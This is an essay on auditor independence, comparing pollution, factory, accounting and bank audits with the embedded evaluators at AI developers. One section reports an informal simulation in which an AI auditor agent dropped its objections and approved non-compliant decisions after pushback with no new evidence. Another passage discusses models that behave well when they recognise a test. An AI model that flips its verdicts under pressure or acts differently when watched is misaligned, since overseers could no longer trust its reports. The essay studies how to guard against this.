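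Private tests can also widen the gap between score and user satisfaction. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, replacing public tests with private ones narrowed this gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. The private version of the clinical test gave more credit for reasoning, which developers were already good at, so scores rose but user satisfaction did not.

### Rotation as a source of fresh tests

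Truong and colleagues modelled a single evaluator with no payments and no veto, but their argument gives a reason, unrelated to bribery, to rotate evaluators. Suppose a developer has 40 assessments of eight tasks each. If one evaluator does them all, the developer sees 320 of its tasks, and the fraction in the formula reaches 44 per cent. If four evaluators take turns and each asks different kinds of questions, the developer sees 80 tasks from each, and the fraction for the next evaluator is 17 per cent. If all four ask the same kinds of questions, the fraction is still 44 per cent.

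Rotation also works better if the developer learns who the next evaluator is only after training has finished. Suppose each of the four evaluators tests two of the eight skills, and a developer with limited resources can train a new model for each assessment. Under a published schedule, the developer can concentrate on two skills at a time. Random selection after training forces it to prepare for all eight. This benefit remains even if every evaluator is incorruptible.

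An incumbent evaluator could achieve much of what rotation does by widening its own tests, and it would already know the developer's systems. Evaluators could also exchange private tasks. Rotation is most useful if the incumbent has become complacent, as evaluators do in the model by Bova et al., or if a newcomer has expertise the incumbent lacks. Switching to a newcomer with fewer tests makes things worse, and changing all the tests makes it hard to tell whether the developer's models are becoming more dangerous. Having every evaluator run the same small private set of tasks would keep results comparable, although developers would gradually learn about those tasks too.

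For frontier AI, the argument applies best to tests that developers can train for. If a developer trains its model to behave well in familiar test situations, a new evaluator who tests different situations may find that the model still misbehaves. New tests help much less for checking whether a company followed its safety commitments, since that depends on access to records and staff.

### An AI auditor that changed its mind

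If evaluators use AI agents for part of their work, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack, developers might influence the agents as well. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal simulation in which one AI agent had to justify a company decision and another had to audit it. The 150 cases covered purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of weaknesses in AI models. In each case the evidence fell slightly short of what company policy required.

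In 12 per cent of cases, the auditor first objected, then changed its verdict to "compliant" after the other agent replied without giving any new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced the rate to 4 per cent. In 25 cases where the other agent couldn't reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision.

A single informal test of invented cases shows little about real evaluations. Even if the true rate of wrong approvals without a reply were 12 per cent, a test of 25 cases would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding none. Whether an explanation adds evidence is also partly a matter of judgement. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which keeps the evidence fixed while a superior, a colleague or the client challenges the AI auditor, sometimes hinting at a career benefit or a job.

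The informal simulation did not include rotation or a veto, and its result depends on letting the audited agent answer the auditor's exact objection. Human evaluators also let developers respond to draft findings, which is reasonable because evaluators sometimes make mistakes. An evaluator could keep this safeguard but record the AI auditor's first verdict and have a person check any change that isn't based on new evidence.

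## Pollution and factory auditors

Researchers have also run field experiments on who chooses and pays auditors, though not in AI. In the best-known one, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the terms on which auditors measured industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Readings just below the limit

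Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board.

The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped measurements. The board didn't trust the reports, and its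 review of them was mostly a formality.

To find out what the plants emitted, the researchers sent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. For particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit and that 73 per cent were just below it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. The engineers found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded the limit and only 19 per cent were just below it.

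The engineers' readings did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if the auditors' cluster had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Some auditors had apparently written down a figure just under the limit without measuring anything, which made dirty plants look better and a few clean ones look worse. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

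This happened even though plants had to change auditors every three years. The board may not have enforced that rule, and nobody compared the system with one without rotation, so rotation may still have prevented something worse. But a plant that had to replace its auditor could choose another lenient one, and each audit firm knew that a reputation for leniency would attract new clients.

### Four changes at once

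The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the firms that had volunteered.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
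3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

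The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some auditors still cheated. For particulate matter, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant that had hired it directly. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms joining the experiment. An audit firm's honesty depended heavily on its terms of work, which is a reason not to rely on an evaluator's reputation alone.

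About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28 per cent. The fall came mostly from cleaner waste water at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Its size is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

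The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in less than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. Gujarat's auditors couldn't close a plant themselves, but they reported to a regulator that could. Without that regulator, a plant would have had little reason to pay to clean up after an honest report.

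Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. The figures rest on strong assumptions.

### What random assignment contributed

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

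The experiment provides even less evidence about rotation. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing their auditors, but it also made the same auditor unlikely to return, because 27 firms worked under the new system in the second year. Separating the two effects would have required a third group of plants, each with a permanent, randomly chosen auditor. If those auditors had been as honest as the rotating ones, rotation would have been unnecessary.

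There is some evidence on the other parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during 2009, presumably because the plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when pay for accuracy began. Plants in the old system showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but they hadn't randomised its timing. They also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, so new auditors may account for part of the jump.

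The evidence on repeat measurements is more tentative. Late in the second year, engineers also began checking plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Audit firms with a client that had recently been checked then reported more accurately at plants in the old system, apparently because they had realised that checks could happen there too.

Higher pay alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Firms that earned the higher fee in the new system still reported less truthfully for the plants that hired them directly. The fee may have helped when combined with the checks, because a well-paid auditor has more to lose if the board excludes it.

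Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a randomly assigned auditor earns too little to pay for laboratory tests, it will still make up its results. If nobody checks its work, a plant that can't offer it next year's contract can still bribe it on the day of the visit. And if plants can choose their auditors, lenient ones will keep finding clients even if their work is checked. In the bribery model, random assignment reduces what a plant can offer an auditor, and repeat measurements raise *d*, the auditor's cost of misreporting.

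The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn, as in accounting. That reasoning would also apply to embedded AI evaluators.

### Gujarat after the experiment

The board adopted at least part of the new system. In 2015 it made random assignment of auditors compulsory across the state, and since March of that year a computer has assigned them, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also reports that the board adopted both measures.

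J-PAL's account of the statewide scheme gives no results and doesn't mention repeat measurements or pay for accuracy. If the board dropped these two parts, it dropped the only ones for which Duflo and colleagues had any evidence of separate effects. The 80 per cent fall in false reports would then be a poor guide to what the state achieves today.

India has since introduced national rules on environmental audits, which took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, but Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. Nearly half of the 11,562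 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant that year. The shortage explains why the government wants outside auditors, but it also leaves fewer officials to check the auditors' work.

### Factory auditors who return

Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditing companies to inspect working conditions at their suppliers. These inspections can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a standard that forbids locked emergency exits. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

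In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries to find out when auditors report more problems. One large, unnamed auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, about 70 per cent of them in China. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, underpayment and blocked exits, and reported 6.5 per audit on average.

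| Feature of the audit | Reported violations |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (about 0.3 per audit) |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer (about 0.6) |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 2% more (about 0.14) |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more (about 0.35) |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more (about 0.4) |

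More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year of experience added less. Teams with a graduate degree did no better than others, so training in the job seems to matter more than general education.

These are correlations, because nobody assigned auditors or payment at random. Returning auditors might find fewer violations only because they arrive later, after the factory has fixed its worst problems. Average violations fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit in the data to 6.6 at the second and 5.4 at the third. The company might also have sent its best-trained people to the worst factories.

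Short and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for how many audits it had already had. They also adjusted for the year, the size of the team, whether the factory knew the date in advance and whether the visit was a narrower follow-up. The company told them that it chose auditors based on language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. For training and experience, they also ran a test based on averages at the company's local offices, which shouldn't depend on conditions at any one factory, and found no sign of bias. They did no such test for returning auditors or payment. They acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could still explain the results, and call for randomised experiments.

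The finding on returning auditors is the least robust. When Short and colleagues left out either each factory's first recorded audit or audits done by one person, the difference shrank to about 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. The effect of training also weakened in both cases, but the difference between payers persisted.

A deeper problem is that nobody repeated these inspections to check the results. The Gujarat researchers knew what the chimneys emitted, but Short and colleagues had only the auditors' own lists of violations. A returning auditor might list fewer violations for three reasons. They might want to please a manager they have come to like, which would be capture. They might look only where they found problems last time. Or they might correctly judge that something a newcomer would list is not a violation. Replacing the auditor would help in the first two cases,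 but in the third it would only add items that are not violations.

The researchers were less cautious in *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), where they wrote that their findings support both rotating auditors and ending payment by the audited company. The case for ending such payment is stronger, because the difference linked to it is twice as large as the one linked to rotation and much steadier. Replacing a returning auditor helps about as much as two training courses, so a replacement with less training could cancel the gain. That is a real risk with so few capable AI evaluators.

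The study also concerns individual auditors rather than auditing companies, since every auditor worked for the same company. It is more relevant to Accenture sending new staff to Anthropic than to METR and Apollo Research replacing each other. Several managers at auditing companies told the researchers that auditors work faster at sites they already know, which would matter even more at an AI developer.

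### Repeating an AI evaluation

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms include nothing like Gujarat's repeat measurements. They don't provide for a second team to rerun a random share of an evaluator's tests to check the results. Such checks could expose leniency whatever its cause, whether money, hope of future access or friendship, but they would be much harder to carry out than in Gujarat.

The college engineers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets as the auditors, using the same standard methods. But AI tests can be extremely sensitive to details. For example, Astra's attacks on outside software almost disappeared once the UK AI Security Institute ruled out internet access more explicitly. A second team that worded its instructions slightly differently could get a very different result, even if both teams were honest.

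Even an exact copy of the test would give varying results, because models don't behave the same way every time. If a model misbehaves in 12 per cent of runs on average, a second team that can do only 50 runs will usually see anything from 2 to 10 cases. If this variation hides half of the false reports, an evaluator's expected penalty for filing one also falls by half. More runs would help, but they take time and money.

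The second team would also need the developer's consent, because the public version of a model may have filters that the tested version lacked, and only the developer has the checkpoints from training. A developer that liked a lenient report could protect the evaluator by refusing a repeat. A law or contract could require the developer to keep a copy of the tested model and give the second team the same access as the first. Someone other than the developer should choose which tests to repeat, and only after the first evaluator has filed its report, so that the evaluator can't be careful only with those tests.

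AI also lacks agreed limits like Gujarat's 150 milligrams. Where a developer's own safety framework is vague about what would stop a release, an evaluator can report every number correctly but interpret the results leniently, and repeating the test would not expose the leniency. Clear limits would let outsiders look for suspicious clusters of results just below them, but only with enough results to compare. The Gujarat researchers had more than a thousand readings, whereas the leading AI developers release a handful of major models a year.

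Repeating a test also cannot correct a flaw in the test itself. If a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, two honest teams will get the same misleading result. Gujarat's engineers had an advantage because they came unannounced, while plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. The closest equivalent for AI would be to compare the test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which again requires access from the developer.

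Pay for accuracy is harder still to transfer. In Gujarat, an auditor whose reading matched the engineers' was close to the truth. But if two evaluators judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, paying the first for agreeing with the second rewards it for guessing what the second will conclude. An evaluator that noticed a danger everyone else had missed would earn less. Accuracy pay should therefore cover only results that others can reproduce, such as how often a model breaks into a test network.

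The stakes are also far higher in AI. The plants in the experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each, and the least accurate auditors earned a third less than the most accurate. If an AI evaluation cost $1 million, the same rule would put about $330,000 of the evaluator's fee at risk. A developer that expected to earn $10 million a day from a release could cover that loss with less than an hour's income. Evaluators whose results didn't match repeat measurements would need to face much heavier penalties, such as publication of the discrepancy and exclusion from future work.

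Much of what embedded evaluators do is more like inspecting a factory than measuring its chimney emissions, since they examine records and talk to staff. A second evaluator could reread a random sample of the same records, but could not repeat an interview under the same conditions, because employees may have discussed the first one by then. Evaluators could make such checks easier by keeping a log of what they examined and why they dismissed each possible problem. Several proposals would create a central fund for AI assessments. Such a fund could pay for the second review and withhold part of the first evaluator's fee until it was finished.

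## Accountants and bank examiners

Publicly traded companies must have an outside accounting firm check their accounts, and they normally choose and pay that firm themselves. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have kept this arrangement and tried to limit the damage by making rotation compulsory. Economists have studied the results on a far larger scale than in the bribery experiments. Banks also answer to government examiners, some of whom spend years inside a single bank, as embedded evaluators might at an AI developer.

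### Enron and its auditor

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships tied to its own executives to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting on top of the audit fee, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). An inquiry by Enron's board found that Andersen had earned $5.7 million from advice that included how to account for the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen was in effect checking accounting that it had helped to design. The inquiry concluded that Andersen had probably failed in its professional duties, including its duty to warn the board about weak controls over dealings with the partnerships.

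Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the fees had made his firm less vigilant. Some accounts put the consulting income at as much as $100 million a year. According to CFO magazine, Berardino conceded that this was a lot of money, but said Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and Enron brought in a fraction of 1 per cent of its fees. On the lower figure, consulting for Enron made up about 0.3 per cent of Andersen's revenue. Accenture would depend on Anthropic for a similarly small share of its revenue, so Andersen would have passed Anthropic's test of financial independence.

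Andersen's size did little to protect its independence because individual partners, such as David Duncan at Enron, ran its audits. A client that hardly matters to a global firm can decide the career of the partner in charge. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times that an auditor who says no too often loses the client, while one who agrees to everything could end up in jail. He added that nobody yet knew enough to tell whether Enron's fees had influenced Andersen's judgement.

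The scandal destroyed Andersen within a year. In the bribery model's terms, the firm's *d* was enormous, but the people who made the decisions bore only part of it. A large consultancy could have the same problem if the team it embeds at an AI developer gets most of its work from that developer.

### Limits on partners and on firms

The U.S. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 203 limits the lead partner on an audit, and the partner who reviews the work, to five years in a row with the same client. Since the 1970s, the profession's own rules had normally rotated lead partners after five years and later seven, with a two-year break before they could return, according to Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. A milder rotation rule was therefore already in place when Enron collapsed.

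The SEC (2003), the US stock market regulator, wrote the detailed rules. It also restricted the other services an accounting firm may sell to a company it audits, and required a committee of the company's board to approve any it still allowed in advance. These restrictions dealt more directly with what had gone wrong at Enron. A similar rule for AI evaluators might force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing other business with it.

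The European Union went further in 2014 with Regulation 537/2014, which makes listed companies, banks and insurers replace the whole accounting firm after ten years. FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) lists two extensions, to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender and to 24 if two firms share the work. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) includes a survey showing that the rules for partners vary by country.

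| Place | Who has to change | Longest stay | Break before returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and review partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| United States | Other partners covered by the rule | 7 years | 2 years |
| Australia | Lead partner | 5 years | 5 years, up from 2 in 2004 |
| European Union | Lead partner | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union | The accounting firm | 10 years, or up to 24 with extensions | 4 years |

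According to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), Congress considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms after Enron, but after heavy lobbying by accountants it required rotation only for partners and staff. In November 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, doubted that firm rotation was the most efficient way to improve audits. Its main concern, quoted in *Audit rotation misinformation*, was losing the old auditor's knowledge of the company.

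In 2011 James Doty, head of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accounting firms, reopened the question of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. His inspectors were still finding what he called "seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors, whose job calls for scepticism. The proposal drew more than 600 letters of opposition, according to *The Debate Continues Over Mandatory Auditor Rotation* by Weaver, itself an accounting firm. Accounting firms, their clients and board members argued that rotation would raise costs and disrupt business without improving audits. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB dropped the idea.

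Without such a rule, companies seldom change auditors. Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson found that US companies kept the same auditor from one year to the next about 95 per cent of the time, even during the financial crisis, according to the University of Chicago's business school. If that rate held, the average relationship would last 20 years.

### A new partner from the same firm

A new audit partner might notice what the old one missed. The old partner might also correct problems before leaving, knowing that a successor will soon read the files. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found signs of both in China, using government data from 2006 to 2010 on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts, so these data show an auditor's work unusually directly.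 Partners made adjustments significantly more often in their last year before mandatory rotation, and their successors did so in their first year.

This pattern is much weaker among American partners. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the study by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, uses confidential PCAOB data on six large accounting firms from 2008 to 2014. The sample includes more than 3,300 clients, which made up about 85 per cent of the US stock market by value. The five-year limit caused 62 per cent of the 3,852 changes of lead partner.

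Gipper and colleagues measured audit quality in several ways, including accruals, which are entries for money that has not yet changed hands. Many accruals rely on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, so managers can use them to make a company's results look better. On average, audit quality did not fall as partners approached the five-year limit, and it hardly improved when a new partner took over. The sample was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals of 0.07 per cent of a company's assets, so the researchers probably didn't miss a substantial effect.

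Companies did announce more corrections to earlier accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which suggests that some new partners found old mistakes. But CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020) reported that errors in the new accounts were no less common. The same article describes a smaller study of 171 compulsory changes, which found some evidence of more serious errors in the first year or two under a new partner. The researchers urged caution because such errors are rare.

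Accounting firms work hard to make these partner changes go smoothly. New partners put in more hours in their first year, while fees fall. At large clients, the successor often shadows the outgoing partner before taking over. This preserves knowledge, but the successor may bring less of a fresh look because they learn the client's explanations from someone who has already accepted them.

The most recent large study, by Biswas and colleagues, also found little effect. In 25,756 annual accounts of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023, the quality of accruals did not change when a new partner from the same audit firm took over, either immediately or over the following years. The five-year limit caused only 17 per cent of the partner changes. In most of the others, the firm had moved the partner earlier.

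These results don't show that a partner could safely stay for 20 years, because researchers have been unable to observe long tenures since the limits took effect. If a limit prevents audits from getting worse, studies done under it will find these same flat results. Before Australia introduced its limit, Carey and Simnett (2006) had found worse audits at firms outside the largest ones when a partner stayed with a client for more than seven years. AI evaluators are more like those smaller firms, which can't spare senior people to shadow one another.

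Two other Chinese studies suggest when partner rotation fails. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that partners who returned to a former client after the required two-year break treated the client more favourably than partners in cases without such a return. It also found that companies that had faced larger corrections just before the break ended were more likely to get the old partner back. In the repeated game from the bribery section, a short break keeps *q*, the chance of meeting again, well above zero.

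Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese companies. Audits improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, except where a few large firms dominated the market or legal institutions were more developed. A few large firms also dominate AI evaluation, which suggests that rotation may not help there, although it might because AI evaluators have very little legal backing.

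### A new firm

Changing the whole firm brings in people with different colleagues and habits. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared the issues that auditors in 29 European countries singled out in their reports as most important. The list changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only a little when a new partner did. The new topics show that the new firm wasn't copying its predecessor's list, though they aren't necessarily better.

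Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, so it offers the longest record. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that departing firms worked as hard as ever in their last year but charged 7 per cent more than normal. Incoming firms charged 16 per cent less than normal and worked 17 per cent more hours, so they earned about 28 per cent less per hour. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. Audited earnings figures were less reliable in a new firm's first three years than later, and Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation.

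The first-year discount also creates a new kind of dependence. A firm that starts at a loss needs the client to keep it long enough to recover the money, so it has a reason to be agreeable early on. An AI evaluator that spent months learning a developer's systems for a low fee would have the same incentive. A fund that paid for the learning period separately would remove it.

A second Italian study is more favourable to rotation. Companies appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected the best audits in the third term, when the firm could no longer be reappointed. They judged quality by how cautious the accounts were. The third term was best, according to Bocconi University's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*.

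By the third term, however, the firm had also known the company for at least six years. Greater knowledge would improve the audits too, and it is the explanation that fits the other Italian study. A sudden improvement in the seventh year would suggest that audits improved because the firm could no longer be reappointed, while a gradual one would suggest that the firm was learning. Either way, the best terms for an evaluator would be a single long, non-renewable appointment. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research are nearly the opposite, because they are short and could lead to further work.

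Short appointments can harm an audit even when they cannot be renewed. Italy now limits a partner to seven years and a firm to nine, so if one partner serves the full seven years, the next has only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found worse audits at companies whose partner had the shorter term. They argue that such partners have less reason to get to know the client, and that the previous partners pass on too little of what they learned.

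In the Australian study, audits improved after a change of firm, but only from the new firm's second year. Lower quality in the first year was more pronounced at smaller accounting firms, with smaller clients and under less experienced partners. In the US data, the PCAOB was more likely to find fault with an audit in a new firm's first year. Companies sometimes change auditors because they are in trouble, which may explain part of this.

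There is also evidence that audit firms can stay too long. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2018), a study by Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang found that the US limit on partners "did not eliminate the negative effect of long auditor tenure". This fits the Italian results if audits improve while a firm is learning and get worse many years later. For embedded AI evaluators, the more immediate danger is knowing too little, because their longest current pilot with published dates is four months.

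Disclosure costs less than rotation. The PCAOB now makes firms state how long they have audited each client. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) found some evidence that accounts became more cautious after this rule took effect, whether the auditor was new or had served the client for decades. The rule applied to everyone at once, so the improvement may have had other causes. AI evaluators could disclose how long they have worked for each developer, and any agreement for future work, at almost no cost.

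Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar conflict of interest because the issuers of the debt usually pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take new mortgage securities to whichever agency offered the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. The EU introduced compulsory rotation in 2013, but only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from other packaged debts. An agency may rate new re-securitisations based on the same originator's assets for at most four years, and small agencies are exempt. The European Commission had proposed a much broader rule, but because three agencies dominated the market, it would often have moved an issuer from one of them to another, and the issuer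 would still have paid the agency.

### Strict and lenient bank examiners

Many American banks are chartered by a state and answer to both that state's regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the two regulators take turns, with one examination every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size and condition. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

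*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this schedule to compare how the two regulators treated the same bank. Its main sample covers state banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010. Because the law fixed the timing, neither the bank nor the regulators could schedule the stricter examiner for when the bank looked strongest. Differences in the ratings therefore mostly reflect differences between the examiners.

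*Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that state examiners partly offset this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge. The state examiners' leniency seems to have done harm. In the 2012 version of the study, states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and in the 2013 version, a state regulator's leniency towards a bank predicted severe trouble at that bank later. These results count against the explanation that state examiners gave milder ratings because they knew their local banks better, since those ratings should then have proved accurate.

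Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation between versions. In 2012, they wrote that capture by the banking industry explained some of the differences between states. A year later, they found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a job at a bank, and attributed the gap to state regulators' smaller resources and concern for the local economy. That concern can produce the same lenient rating as corruption. A government institute that tests AI models might be lenient for a similar reason if its ministers want the national AI industry to grow.

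Alternation guaranteed that a strict examiner would review the bank, but it also let a lenient one reverse some of the downgrades, so the strict examiner's findings might not have an effect for long. Suppose a strict examiner always downgrades a weak bank, and the lenient one who follows reverses half of the downgrades. The bank then carries the low rating only three quarters of the time. It would carry that rating all the time under two strict examiners and perhaps never under two lenient ones.

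AI developers could exploit alternation more easily than banks can, because a bank operates continuously while a developer chooses when to release a model and could save the riskiest one for the lenient evaluator's turn. Having both evaluators assess every release would prevent this. French law has long required many companies to hire two accounting firms for one audit, and *Mandated joint audits* (2026) found that these companies pay higher fees but have a lower risk of a faulty audit. The study presents the higher fees as payment for extra work.

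Alternation has the clear advantage of exposing leniency. The researchers could tell that one group of examiners was milder than the other without knowing each bank's true condition, because they had thousands of examinations to compare. Two AI evaluators taking turns on a few major releases a year would need many years to show a convincing difference, and by then the tests and the models would have changed.

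### Examiners who work inside banks

The largest US banks have examiners on site all year. After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its staff had not acted on the dangers at the banks they supervised. Beim's confidential report of August 2009 described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. The search for consensus inside the New York Fed weakened their findings. One employee told Beim that within three weeks of starting work at a bank, they had seen capture set in.

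Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of the specialists it hired to make supervision tougher. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on them. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 when she refused.

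Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, examiners discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady. They asked Goldman some questions, then worried among themselves that pressing harder might make the bank less open with them.

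The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so the case did not resolve the dispute over the facts. Her superiors may have honestly believed that Goldman's various documents added up to a policy. The excerpts also come from one team over a few months, so they can't show how often examiners held back.

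Still, the worry about Goldman's openness is significant because these examiners had a legal right to the information. An AI evaluator who asks too many awkward questions risks losing access as well as the staff's goodwill. Beim's findings and Segarra's account also indicate that much of the pressure came from inside the supervisor, which can happen without a bank offering anyone anything. An evaluator such as METR could guard against this by letting staff who disagree with a report publish a dissent under their own names.

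On-site bank examiners are the closest of these cases to embedded AI evaluators. They watch the work as it happens, talk to staff every day and see records that outsiders don't, whereas accountants mostly check past transactions and rating agencies mostly rely on what the issuer gives them. But examiners have much stronger backing than embedded AI evaluators, because their agencies can demand documents, impose fines and restrict a bank's business. A bank has some influence over which agency supervises it, since it can choose between a state and a national charter, but it can't choose or dismiss the examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators and can end their access.

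AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can publish their findings. Bank ratings and examination reports are confidential, and the public heard about the Santander meeting only because Segarra had recorded it. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic subject to narrow redactions, so its superiors would find it harder to bury a conclusion. An evaluator who needs the developer's approval to publish lacks this advantage and also lacks a bank examiner's legal powers.

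Rotation is hard to time for people who work on site. If Beim's source was right, familiarity can become a problem within three weeks. But in 178 interviews by Daugherty and colleagues (2012), summarised by Biswas and colleagues, American audit partners said they need up to three years to understand a new client fully. Both figures are impressions, but they suggest that any term long enough to build expertise is also long enough for friendships to form.

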